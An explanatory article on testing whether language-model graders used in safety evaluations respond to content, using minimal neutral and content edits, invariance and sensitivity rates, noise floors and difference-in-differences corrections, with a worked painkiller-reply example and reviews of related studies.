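# Do language-model graders in safety evaluations respond to content? Evidence from minimal edits

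## How language models grade safety evaluations, and what a minimal edit tests

A safety evaluation sends a language model requests that it should refuse or handle with care, and counts how often its answers give help that could do harm. People can grade the answers, but *LLM judges on trial*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes human grading as expensive and slow while the volume of evaluations keeps growing. Researchers have therefore handed much of the grading to language models. A model in this role is a grader (the literature also uses "judge" and "autograder"), and the text it scores is the response, which may be a single reply or the full record of an agent's actions.

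Whether the scores can be trusted depends on what the grader responds to. It might label a response harmful because of the instructions in it, or because the response is long, blunt and set out in numbered steps, as harmful instructions often are. To tell these apart, a researcher can make a minimal edit, which changes one property of the response and leaves the rest as it was, and then have the response graded again.

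### From a request to a headline figure

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) describes the usual procedure for a typical benchmark, HarmBench, which is a public set of 400 harmful requests. The evaluator sends each request to the tested model and stores the response, then gives the grader a prompt containing the response and a rubric, a written definition of what counts as harmful. Zhang's rubric defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour in the request. The grader returns a verdict, "harmful" or "not harmful", with a short rationale, in a format that a program can read. The program divides the number of "harmful" verdicts by the number of responses. If 60 of the 400 responses are labelled harmful, the comparison table reports a harmful-response rate of 15%.

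Developers report the same kind of figure in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model to describe its tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a set of tests called the Production Benchmarks, which uses conversations that represent difficult examples from real traffic. The headline figure is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies. The passage on this benchmark mentions "graders" without describing them, but OpenAI stated in the GPT-5 system card that it used "LLM-based grading models" for the earlier version, so language models probably still do the grading. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI defined the metric it used then as the share of the assistant's messages that do not violate safety policies, which is also an average over single verdicts.

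Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a harmless response rate for prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% without a system prompt (the instructions a product adds to every conversation) and 99.53% with the one Anthropic uses on its consumer site. Anthropic does not say in that section whether a model or a person labels the responses. For longer conversations, it uses a separate rubric for each risk area and warns readers not to compare scores across areas.

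A grader's mistakes usually have a fairly small effect on an average, but they can matter much more when verdicts are combined in other ways. In one jailbreak test (a jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals), OpenAI lets an automated attacker try *n* times, and Astra succeeds only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all *n* attempts. Suppose the grader wrongly labels one safe response in 100 as harmful. This error adds at most about one percentage point to an average, but over 100 attempts the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, if the errors are independent. OpenAI had already conceded in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that with many attempts the grader has to be as robust as the model. False alarms can also distort estimates of rare harms. In the same card, OpenAI estimates 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 turns of conversation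 and cautions that automatic labels may lack precision for uncommon behaviours. A grader with one false alarm in 10,000 turns would add about ten to that count.

### Kinds of score and kinds of grader

HarmBench verdicts are binary. UK AISI lists two other formats, ordinal scores (such as a rating from 1 to 10) and counts (such as the number of mistakes in a response). A grader can also compare responses, either by picking the better or safer of two (pairwise grading) or by ranking several (listwise grading).

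The grading format affects what an edit can reveal. A binary label changes only when a response crosses the line between "safe" and "harmful", so a grader may respond to an edit and still return the same label. An ordinal score can show smaller changes, but someone has to decide how large a change matters. Pairwise grading puts the original and edited text side by side, which probably makes a one-word change easier to catch than grading them separately. But a preference is only relative, since the safer of two harmful responses is still harmful. Graders also tend to favour a response because of the order in which the two are shown. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on language models as evaluators, includes this among the many biases it collects.

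Safety evaluations use two kinds of grader, which get their standard of harm from different sources. The first is a general-purpose model with a rubric in its prompt, and an evaluator can change its standard by rewriting the rubric. Zhang used Claude Sonnet 4-6 this way and tried two procedures with the same definition of harm. In one, the grader split the response into separate claims and called the whole response harmful if any claim gave actionable dangerous information. In the other, it made a single overall assessment. The second kind is a safety classifier, a language model that its developer has trained specifically for the task, such as Llama Guard, the example Chehbouni and colleagues give. Companies built these classifiers mainly as guardrails, to check users' inputs and models' outputs against a fixed list of categories such as violence, hate speech, weapons and suicide. A classifier's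 standard comes largely from its training examples, including any incidental features the harmful examples shared.

### Reliability and construct validity

The construct is the property that a grader is meant to measure, such as whether a response gives usable harmful help in a safety evaluation. Reliability is how consistently the same response gets the same score when it is graded again. Construct validity is how well scores reflect the construct rather than something that merely accompanies it.

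Chehbouni and colleagues draw on measurement theory from the social sciences, which links reliability and validity to different kinds of error. Random error makes repeated measurements disagree and so reduces reliability, while systematic error shifts them all in the same direction and reduces validity. Repeating the measurement averages out random error but leaves systematic error unchanged. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a thermometer welded to one reading, which is perfectly consistent but measures nothing.

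The biases that UK AISI mentions are mostly systematic: higher grades for models from the grader's own family, and preferences for longer outputs or for particular styles or keywords. Chehbouni and colleagues discuss the preference for length under reliability, but by their own definitions it belongs under validity, because a preference that pushes scores the same way on every run is a systematic error.

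Chehbouni and colleagues mainly argue that researchers adopted language-model graders before checking four assumptions: that the graders can stand in for human judgement, are capable evaluators, scale, and are cheap. The first matters most here. Researchers usually defend a grader by showing that its scores correlate with human scores. Chehbouni and colleagues classify this as convergent validity, one of seven aspects of construct validity in the framework they use, and consider it weak support when the human scores are themselves doubtful. Their example is SummEval, a benchmark of text summaries whose human annotators compared five summaries at a time and rated fluency from 1 to 5. Later studies that validated graders on SummEval asked for ratings from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, or for a choice between two summaries, and often changed or dropped the definition of fluency. If two such sets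 of scores correlate highly, it is unclear what they have in common. The paper argues from a selective reading of the literature and reports no new measurements, so it shows that the usual defence is incomplete but not how badly any given grader fails.

The defence is still in current use. *Edit Recommendation* (2026), a study of whether models can predict the changes that users will ask for (safety is not its subject), includes a check of its grader against a human annotator who could not see the grader's results. The two agreed on 93 pairs out of 100. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is

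κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The grader had accepted half of the pairs and rejected half, so chance agreement was 0.50 and kappa was (0.93 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.86. The paper concludes that the results "confirm the validity" of the grader. The results are good evidence that the grader would agree with this annotator on similar pairs, but they do not establish which features of a pair its verdicts depend on.

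A grader can consistently match human labels without checking whether a response is harmful. Suppose that in a test set of 200 responses, every safe response is a refusal that opens with an apology, and every harmful one is a list of instructions with no apology. A grader that checks only for the apology would agree with the human labels on all 200, every time it was run. But it would also mark as safe a response that apologises and then gives the instructions.

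Responses close to this one do occur. Anthropic traced part of Fable 5.1's lower score to replies that refused the explicit request but then gave related operational detail. In one case the model declined to name a dose for an injection, then gave specifics on how to make an injection safer. Anthropic had made its grading "deliberately conservative" to see more kinds of failure, so the grading flagged many replies of this type, including some that actively discouraged drug use. The 94.67% score is therefore a valid measure of how often responses pass a strict reading of the policy, but a less valid measure of how often they would leave a user unharmed.

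Real test sets are seldom as lopsided as the imaginary one, but Chen and colleagues found that they have the same kind of bias. On five public sets of labels for pairs of responses, simple predictors with access only to surface form matched 55% to 67% of the labels, where guessing would match about half. They matched 67.4% on MT-Bench, a well-known set of human votes on chatbot answers. Another set, RewardBench, was designed to remove the advantage of length by keeping each preferred response no longer than its rival. This reversed the bias, so that a rule that always picks the shorter response is right on 59.7% of the pairs. A grader can therefore match some of the labels in such sets without any grasp of the construct, although most of the labels still require more than surface form.

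Length can also distort a published ranking. HealthBench scores answers to health questions against a list of criteria, and OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.6 card that longer answers have more chances to meet them. The company now subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. Before this correction, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 with answers averaging 4,222 characters, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6 with answers averaging 1,764. After it, GPT-5.1 scored 50.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the extra text may have been useful to patients, and a fixed deduction per character treats useful text and padding alike.

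### One reply, edited four ways

An edit comes closer to that separation because it holds the rest of the response fixed. Take an imaginary painkiller. Its leaflet allows adults two tablets at a time, at least four hours apart, and no more than eight tablets in 24 hours, and tells people with liver disease to ask a doctor first. A user asks how to take it, and the tested model replies:

"Adults can take two tablets at a time. Wait at least four hours between doses, and take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. If you have liver disease, ask a doctor first."

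The grader has the leaflet and a rubric: label a reply "safe" if it states the leaflet's limits and warnings correctly, and "unsafe" otherwise.

| Version of the reply | Kind of edit | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | safe |
| Same sentences as a bulleted list | neutral | safe |
| Every sentence in other words, with the same limits and warning | neutral | safe |
| "Eight tablets" becomes "eighteen tablets" | content | unsafe |
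| The sentence on liver disease is missing | content | unsafe |

A neutral edit leaves the correct verdict unchanged, and a content edit changes it. The rubric determines which kind an edit is. If the rubric covered only the maximum dose for healthy adults, removing the sentence on liver disease would be a neutral edit. If it covered ease of reading, using a bulleted list might be a content edit. The size of the edit does not determine its kind, a point Chen and colleagues also make. The third version replaces nearly every word and should keep its label, while the fourth adds three letters and should lose it.

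A grader that labels the bulleted list "unsafe" is responding to layout. A grader that labels the "eighteen tablets" version "safe" has failed to detect unsafe content, which is what it is meant to do, and no test of layout or wording would have exposed that failure. Chen and colleagues require a valid grader to keep its verdict under neutral edits and change it under content edits. Both requirements are needed because a grader could pass both neutral edits by always answering "safe", or both content edits by answering "unsafe" to any text that showed signs of editing.

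A higher score after a minimal edit does not by itself show that the grader responded to the changed content, and most of the work on this subject tries to address this weakness. Suppose the grader rates risk from 0 to 10, and gives the original reply a 2 and the "eighteen tablets" version a 6. If the original, graded three more times, gets 2, 5 and 6, the rise could be random variation. If the bulleted list also gets a 6, scores have risen for edited replies in general, whether or not the edit changed the dose.

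These general shifts can be large. Zhang had one grader model score the same stored responses under twelve wordings of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and the share of DeepSeek V3's responses graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. OpenAI cautions that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from older system cards are generally not comparable with new ones. If a researcher graded the original painkiller reply before such a change and the edited one after it, the scores could be the same 2 and 6 even if the grader had failed to detect the extra ten tablets.

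## What a valid grader must do, and how test edits are made

One edited reply cannot show whether a grader responded to the dose or whether its scores had risen generally. A large set that includes both neutral and content edits can, because a general rise should affect both kinds alike. Chen and colleagues express the two requirements for a valid grader as a pair of probabilities, and argue that neither means much without the other.

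### Two conditions and two probabilities

Let g(x) be the verdict that a grader returns on a response x under a fixed rubric, and y\*(x) the correct verdict. An edit T turns x into a new response Tx. The edit is neutral if y\*(Tx) = y\*(x), and it is a content edit if y\*(Tx) ≠ y\*(x). A valid grader satisfies

g(Tx) = g(x) for every neutral edit, and

g(Tx) ≠ g(x) for every content edit.

Real graders fail both conditions some of the time, so Chen and colleagues measure how often each one holds. Invariance (S) and sensitivity (R) are

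S = Pr[g(Tx) = g(x)] for neutral edits,

R = Pr[g(Tx) ≠ g(x)] for content edits,

where the probabilities run over the responses and edits in the test. If 100 neutral edits change 5 verdicts and 100 content edits change 32, then S = 0.95 and R = 0.32, which is close to the average that the paper reports for seven graders. Both numbers depend on the test set as well as the grader. A grader with an S of 0.95 for changes of layout may have a much lower one for changes of length.

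The definitions of S and R allow any combination of values. Chen and colleagues prove this by constructing, for any s and r between 0 and 1, a grader that keeps its original verdict with probability s after a neutral edit and changes it with probability r after a content edit. This is possible because the two rules apply to different edits. Evidence that graders ignore length or layout therefore puts no limit on how often they miss a change in content. But the constructed grader must be given the type of each edit, and real graders are not. In practice the two numbers may well be linked, since a grader that changes its verdict easily will tend to have a high R and a low S.

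A grader that always answers "safe" scores S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes its verdict at every edit scores S = 0 and R = 1. The average of S and R is 0.5 for both, as it is for any grader that is equally likely to change its verdict after either kind of edit. A grader that tosses a coin is another example, because half of its verdicts change whatever the edit.

A single score can exclude both extreme graders. Requiring an average of S and R well above 0.5 does this, and so does using the smaller of the two, which is 0 for both graders. Chen and colleagues therefore go further than their argument supports when they conclude that no single score can distinguish a valid grader from a broken one. But a single score does not show which type of error a grader makes. Graders at (0.95, 0.45) and (0.70, 0.70) have the same average, but the first misses more than half of the content changes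 and the second changes 30% of its verdicts when nothing relevant has changed.

For some purposes a single number is what an evaluator needs. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, consider how to choose a grader for comparing models. Suppose a share p of a model's responses is harmful. The grader labels a fraction TPR of the harmful responses "harmful" (the true-positive rate), and a fraction FPR of the safe ones (the false-positive rate), so the reported share is

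TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

If two models' true violation rates differ by Δp, the grader reports a difference of (TPR − FPR) × Δp. A grader with a higher TPR − FPR, called Youden's J, therefore preserves more of the true difference. In one example, 83 of 1,000 responses are violations. Grader A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the other responses, while grader B catches 57% and clears 92%. B has the higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) because violations are rare, but A has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49).

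The equivalent for edits is R − (1 − S), the flip rate under content edits minus the flip rate under neutral ones. This difference is 0 for the constant, always-changing and coin-tossing graders. However, Collot and colleagues' derivation assumes that TPR and FPR are the same for both models. A grader that responds to style violates this assumption whenever the models write differently, so an evaluator still needs to check S separately.

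### Comparing graders along a threshold curve

A grader can often gain sensitivity by giving up some invariance, so comparing graders at their default settings is misleading. In an example from Chen and colleagues, one grader has S = 0.1 and R = 0.9, and a rival has S slightly above 0.9 and R = 0.1. The rival is the better instrument if its threshold can be moved to give R = 0.9 and S slightly above 0.1, even though it looks far less sensitive at its default setting. In their example, it has the higher S at every value of R. They therefore compare graders either by R at a matched S or by the whole curve of S and R across thresholds.

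Commercial models behind an interface do not expose a threshold. A researcher can get round this by asking for a graded score and choosing the cut-off afterwards. Suppose a grader rates the risk of the painkiller replies from 0 to 10. It gives the original a 2, the reworded version a 2, the bulleted list a 4, the "eighteen tablets" version a 6 and the version without the liver warning a 3. Each cut-off then produces its own S and R:

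| Lowest score labelled "unsafe" | Versions labelled "unsafe" | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | "eighteen tablets" | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | "eighteen tablets", bulleted list | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | "eighteen tablets", bulleted list, missing warning | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | all five, including the original | 1 | 0 |

A cut-off of 5 gives the highest R without any error on the neutral edits. At 3, the grader catches the missing warning but also penalises the bulleted list. At 2, it also marks the original "unsafe", so no edit changes the verdict and the grader scores the same as one that always gives the same answer. To handle such points, Chen and colleagues keep, for each level of S, the highest R that the grader reaches at that level or a stricter one.

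The method depends on the quality of the scores. Chen and colleagues' seven graders had between 2 and 9 usable cut-offs. When the same text was graded again at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness, between 41% and 100% of a grader's scores stayed the same. Finer scores were not necessarily more consistent, since Claude Haiku 4.5 had nine usable cut-offs but the lowest share of unchanged scores. Coarse scores also make it impossible to match graders exactly on S. Chen and colleagues required an S of at least 0.90, and the graders' actual values ranged from 0.906 to 0.979. With 96 neutral edits, that range corresponds to nine changed verdicts at the low end and two at the high end, so the graders with the highest S may have had a lower R than they would have had at 0.90.

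### Earlier tests of the same form

The two conditions come from software testing, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language models by changing their inputs. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one place name with another in a tweet about an airline. A directional test makes a change with an expected effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Google's commercial sentiment classifier failed 20.8% of the tests with place names and 34.6% of those with added negative phrases.

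A classifier that always returns the same sentiment would pass the "You are lame." test, because its output never becomes more positive, but its R would be 0. Unlike R, though, CheckList's directional tests specify which way the output may move.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues had experts make small changes to items from ten language datasets, mostly changes that altered the correct answer. Models performed up to 25% worse on the altered items than on the original test sets. A stricter measure, contrast consistency, gives credit only if the model answers every version in a set correctly. The researchers warn that such tests can reveal a model's faults but can't prove it has none, because nobody can label every text close to the original.

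*Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to evaluators, testing automatic metrics for generated text. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) then applied it to language-model graders. Its set contains 2,400 edited answers, of which 516 should keep their score and the rest should lose points for errors in facts, reasoning, writing or following instructions. Chen and colleagues state that, to their knowledge, earlier work on graders never measured the response to edits that change the correct verdict, but the 2024 study did. Their narrower contribution is to report both probabilities at a matched S and to use annotators who do not know which text is the edited one.

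### Why neither edit size nor the response alone settles the class

No easy measure, such as the number of words changed, can tell in general which edits are neutral. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) proves this by considering a distance that always places two items with the same correct label closer together than two with different labels. Anyone who had this distance could label any new item correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour, so building it is as hard as solving the original task.

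Tramèr and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits show the problem with relying on size. One image classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep the same label for 87% of test images under any change within a fixed limit. The researchers altered images within that limit so that people read a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and on 12% of those altered by hand. Although S and R may be logically independent, this classifier's invariance to small changes made it miss some that mattered.

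An edit's class also depends on the rubric, so researchers who reuse a set of edits under a new rubric need to sort them again. Graders' verdicts do change with the standard. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that when the safety policy went from strict to lenient, at least 99% of the verdicts that changed went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should.

### Who decides that the correct verdict changed

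Gardner and colleagues noted that automatic methods for making label-changing edits usually require a model that can already do the task. Checking the edits with a model raises the same problem. Suppose 100 edits each make a safe reply harmful, but the checking model detects only 40 and discards the rest. A grader that misses the same 60 will change its verdict only on the other 40, so its R is 0.40 on the full set but 1.00 on the filtered set. The filtered test is circular because it measures the grader's agreement with the checking model.

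Chen and colleagues ran into this problem while building their own test, which concerns overclaiming in science rather than harm. A sentence overclaims if it claims more than its evidence supports. Some of their content edits widen a claim, for example from one river basin to all basins, and others strengthen it, for example by deleting "may". An early version of the procedure kept a content edit only if a model judged that it widened the claim. The model rejected all 12 strengthening edits, each time with a note that mentioned the change but called it unimportant. In a larger set of pairs, the checking model recognised 24.1% of the widening edits and 8.8% of the strengthening ones.

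In the final protocol, one family of models writes the edits, another runs mechanical checks on them, such as whether the facts are unchanged, and the graders come from neither family. People decide whether the correct verdict changed. Three paid annotators independently labelled all 478 pairs of original and edited sentences. They saw each pair in random order beside the evidence, without knowing which sentence was the original or what kind of edit had been made. They recorded whether either sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed and quoted the words that did so.

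On average, two annotators gave the same answer for 85.2% of the pairs. The researchers had set a minimum of 75% before collecting labels and excluded every type of edit that fell below it. All seven types of content edit passed, but two types of neutral edit failed: padding a sentence with extra words (68.9%) and adding an explanatory phrase (40.4%). After the researchers also removed edits whose majority label did not match the edit's purpose, 246 of 288 content edits and 96 of 190 neutral edits remained.

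The model that wrote the edits had earlier padded sentences with phrases such as "as is often observed", "in practice" and "as is well known". Each of these adds a claim that the evidence does not contain, as "as doctors usually advise" would in the painkiller reply. In 67.4% of a first batch of 46 lengthened sentences, a majority of annotators found a change in how strong or broad the claim was. Rewriting the prompt three times did not stop the model from adding such phrases. A program that rejected any edit containing a phrase from a fixed list reduced this to 10.9% in a new batch of 46.

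Removing the filler did not settle the disagreement. One annotator still counted explanatory phrases as changes to the claim in 32 of the 46 new pairs, while the other two almost never did. In one example, "aerosols" became "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". The researchers later added a rule that such a phrase leaves the claim unchanged. But the first annotator's view is reasonable, since a reader who did not know that the particles were artificial would learn something new.

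Losing these edits weakens the measurement of S, because a preference for longer text is one of graders' best-known biases. The 96 remaining neutral edits change only formatting, formality and clause order, so a grader could meet the 0.90 requirement on them and still fail it on longer text. Chen and colleagues accept that their S is an upper bound.

### How well models can check edits

Labelling by hand is slow, so it matters how closely a model can reproduce human decisions. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, checked this for a study of probes, which are simple classifiers that read a concept from a language model's internal activations. The study used restaurant reviews with edits meant to change the opinion of the food or the service. Five crowd workers had already labelled each version. Two models then judged whether an opinion had changed in each of 529 pairs. gpt-oss-120b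 agreed with the majority of workers in 92% of pairs, about as often as a single worker agreed with the majority of the other four. Qwen3-32B agreed with the majority of workers in 77% to 84% of pairs.

Klein accepted an edit only if both models approved it. This rule rejected 84% of the edits that humans had labeled as failures, and 94% of the accepted edits were correct. But it also rejected half of the correct edits. That loss may be acceptable in exchange for clean data in a study of probes, but it is more serious in a test of graders, because if the rejected edits are the subtle ones, R will again come out too high.

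Klein also planted known errors in edits that both models had accepted, then had the models check the results. Reversed opinions passed both models in at most 8% of cases. gpt-oss-120b alone accepted 58% to 68% of changes that made an opinion clearly stronger or weaker, and the share fell to 18% or less only when a Qwen model also had to approve. Chen and colleagues' checking model had the same weakness with strengthened claims, which suggests that a model is a poor sole judge of such edits. Small factual changes passed both models in 52% to 88% of cases. Klein allowed these on purpose, but they would be unacceptable in a safety test, where changing "eight" tablets to "eighteen" might count as one.

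A model that checks edits comes closer to human judgment when it is from a different family than the model that wrote them, but it still judges differently from people. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared how 15 models and 90 people judged whether edits to news articles, film reviews and pairs of sentences had changed the correct label. The models closest to people were from a different family and had no special training on the dataset. Even the best choice of model differed from people by 22.78 percentage points on average in the share of edits it counted as changing the label. The people agreed only moderately with each other (kappa 0.55), so the human figure is also uncertain.

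### Wrong directions and hidden movement

R counts every changed verdict on a content edit, even when the new verdict is wrong. A grader that labels every safe response "harmful" and every harmful response "safe" keeps its verdict under all neutral edits and changes it under all content edits. It therefore has S = 1 and R = 1 and satisfies both of Chen and colleagues' conditions, but its Youden's J is −1 and its contrast consistency is 0.

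Nobody would use such a grader for long, but the same error can affect part of a test set. A grader might label the original painkiller reply "unsafe" because it mentions liver disease, and the edited reply "safe" once that warning is removed. Both labels are wrong, yet they raise R. Recording the correct verdict for each version, and counting only the pairs in which the grader gets both right, fixes this. Checking the direction of changed verdicts, as in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, is not enough, because a grader that changes only one verdict in a thousand has a perfect ratio if that change is in the right direction.

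With binary verdicts, R also depends on the scores of the original replies. Suppose a grader adds three points of risk whenever a reply contains a dangerous dose, and the cut-off is 5. Then R is 0 if the original replies all scored 1, and 1 if they all scored 3. The grader responds to the dose identically in both cases, so a difference in R between two test sets may come partly from how close the original scores were to the cut-off. Chen and colleagues call R a lower bound partly for this reason, but random changes and changes in the wrong direction raise R, so it is a lower bound only where those are rare.

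In safety evaluations, binary verdicts also cannot show whether a grader tracks severity. Suppose a reply already contains enough instructions to count as harmful, and an edit adds a missing quantity that makes them far more dangerous. The correct verdict is "harmful" both times, so the edit is neutral by definition, and a grader that does not respond to it passes the test. Testing whether a grader tracks severity requires a rubric with several levels of harm and human labels for each level.

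## Separating a reaction to content from a shift in the baseline

A score can change even if the grader has not responded to the content. Scores may vary randomly, and grading the same text again measures that variation. The grader may also give edited text higher scores in general, which can be measured with neutral edits of similar size. An average can also change because the researcher left out responses that could not be edited, so the baseline should include the original scores of only the responses that remain.

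### Grading the same text again

The noise floor is how often a grader changes its verdict when given the same input again. Fixing the model version and setting the temperature to 0 does not remove it. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four commercial graders ten times each under these conditions on pairs of chatbot answers. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. Ayyagari suspects the cause is rounding differences that arise when a server processes many requests together, but did not test this. These graders were picking the better answer, so the figures do not carry over to safety labels.

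An average floor can hide large differences between items. When Ayyagari looked only at items on which Gemini 2.5 Pro was ever inconsistent, its flip rate was about 40%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a mean of about 14% for each of two graders over 29 questions, but 56% for GPT-4.1-mini on one reasoning question. A researcher who measures the floor on clear-cut responses and then edits borderline ones will therefore mistake some noise for an effect of the edits. It is safest to measure the floor by regrading the same responses that will be edited.

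*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* expresses the correction as an excess flip rate:

excess flip rate = flip rate after the edit − flip rate between identical runs.

In that study, the researchers edit the safety policy rather than the response, but the formula also works for edited responses. They grade each item three times at temperature 0 and count how many of the three pairs of runs disagree. To estimate the uncertainty, they resample whole items 10,000 times, because verdicts on the same item are not independent.

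Both rates in the formula must use the same kind of comparison. Suppose a grader labels a response "harmful" on 90% of runs. Two single runs disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), but a single run disagrees with the majority of three earlier runs only about 12% of the time. If a researcher compares each edited version with a majority verdict and then subtracts a floor based on single runs, an edit with no effect will seem to reduce disagreement by about six percentage points.

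Subtracting the noise floor also understates large effects, because noise reverses some of the genuine changes. Suppose the floor, n, is the same for every item and the edit changes the grader's usual verdict on a share q of the responses. The observed flip rate is then n + q(1 − 2n), and the excess is q(1 − 2n). With a floor of 14%, an edit that changed the usual verdict on every response would show an excess of 72 percentage points.

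A single earlier verdict can't replace repeated runs. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), a study of graders that label text as biased or neutral, compares each grader's verdict on a noisy copy of a text with its verdict on the clean copy. This removes fixed differences between graders, such as how strict they are. The paper says the method also removes the graders' inconsistency on clean text, but a single clean verdict can't do that, because a second one might have been different.

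### Neutral edits of similar size

Regrading an unchanged response cannot show how a grader reacts to editing in general. A model that rewrites a response may also smooth its grammar, lengthen it or add phrases, and the grader may react to any of these changes. Neutral edits involve similar rewriting but leave the correct verdict the same. The average change in score after neutral edits estimates the baseline shift. Subtracting it from the change after edits that do alter the correct verdict removes the grader's reaction to whatever both kinds of edit have in common.

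For flip rates, the same subtraction also removes noise, because the grader evaluates the neutral versions in fresh runs. The repeated runs are still useful for showing how much of the flip rate under neutral edits is noise and how much is a reaction to layout or wording.

The baseline only controls for features that the neutral edits share with the content edits. If the content edits add 40 words and the neutral ones change only spelling, a grader that prefers long responses will seem to react to content. Chen and colleagues' surviving neutral edits have this weakness because none of them tests length. Ideally, the two kinds of edit match in length, number of changes and position in the text, and the same model writes both.

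### The same items before and after

Editing usually removes some responses from the test, either because they contain no dose to alter or because a checking step rejects the edited version. If the researcher compares the remaining edited versions with all the originals, the difference includes any gap between the responses that stayed and those that dropped out.

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Sense and Sensitivity*, a study of medical triage. Five language models and ten physicians read descriptions of patients and decided whether each patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. The same statistics apply to graders, because these models were also giving yes-or-no verdicts on texts. GPT-4o rewrote the descriptions in four ways: it swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the patient's language more colourful,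 or made it more uncertain.

Gourabathina and colleagues applied the two changes of tone only to sources of messages written in a patient's voice. These supplied 223 of the 671 cases physicians had labelled, and the other 448 were exam questions and clinical vignettes. If patients' messages are harder to judge than exam questions, accuracy will be lower on the tone versions even if the change of tone had no effect. Physicians' own accuracy on tests and referrals was 92.1% on all the unedited cases and 84.5% on the colourful versions. The researchers warn in an appendix that the two figures describe different sets of cases, so the 7.6-point gap is not an estimate of the effect of tone.

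They also ran a matched comparison, keeping only the cases in which the physicians' majority answer was the same before and after the rewrite, and recalculating the models' original accuracy on those cases. GPT-4o then lost an average of 3.6 percentage points across the four kinds of rewrite, compared with about 7 in the unmatched figures. Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2, both only slightly less than in the unmatched figures. The restriction also removed cases in which the rewrite may have changed the medical facts, so matching alone may not explain GPT-4o's smaller loss. For the other two models, most of the loss remained after both corrections.

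The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on the matched cases, but it could hardly have fallen far, so this is weaker evidence of their steadiness than it seems. The researchers defined the correct answer as the physicians' majority answer to the original case, and they kept only the cases in which that majority did not change. Gourabathina and colleagues also concede that an unchanged yes-or-no answer does not prove that the rewritten case is medically equivalent.

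### Difference in differences

Two hypothetical graders show why the baseline shift matters. Both rate the same responses for harm on a scale from 0 to 10, and each content edit makes a response more harmful.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, originals | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Mean score after neutral edits | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Mean score after content edits | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Rise after content edits | 1.9 | 1.4 |
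| Rise after neutral edits | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Net reaction to content | 0.7 | 1.3 |

Grader A's score rises more than Grader B's after a content edit, but most of Grader A's rise also occurs when the content stays the same. Subtracting this baseline shift leaves Grader B with a reaction to content almost twice as large as Grader A's.

The last row is a difference in differences, a method that economists use to estimate the effect of a policy by comparing a region that adopted it with one that did not. For a grader,

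net reaction = (mean after content edits − mean of their originals) − (mean after neutral edits − mean of their originals).

When the content edits and neutral edits start from the same responses, the original scores cancel out, and the net reaction is the content mean minus the neutral mean (4.9 − 4.2 for A). The calculation must include the original scores when the edits start from different responses, which often happens after a check discards some of them.

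The method assumes that the content-edited versions would have shifted as much as the neutral ones if their content had not changed. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. It fails if the content edits are longer than the neutral edits or come from a different model. If some neutral edits add harm by accident, subtracting their shift also removes part of the real reaction to content.

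The formula also assumes that the general shift and the reaction to content are additive. Suppose instead that grader A multiplies the score of any edited text by 1.4. Its neutral versions then go from 3.0 to 4.2, as in the table, and a content version that it would otherwise have scored 3.5 gets 4.9. The reaction to content was 0.5, but the formula gives 0.7.

The method is more misleading when scores reach the limit of the scale. Suppose grader B is tested on responses that already score 9.5. Neutral edits raise them to 9.6. Content edits should raise them to 10.9, but the scale stops at 10, so the net reaction is 0.4. Grader B now appears less sensitive than grader A, although it reacts to content as before.

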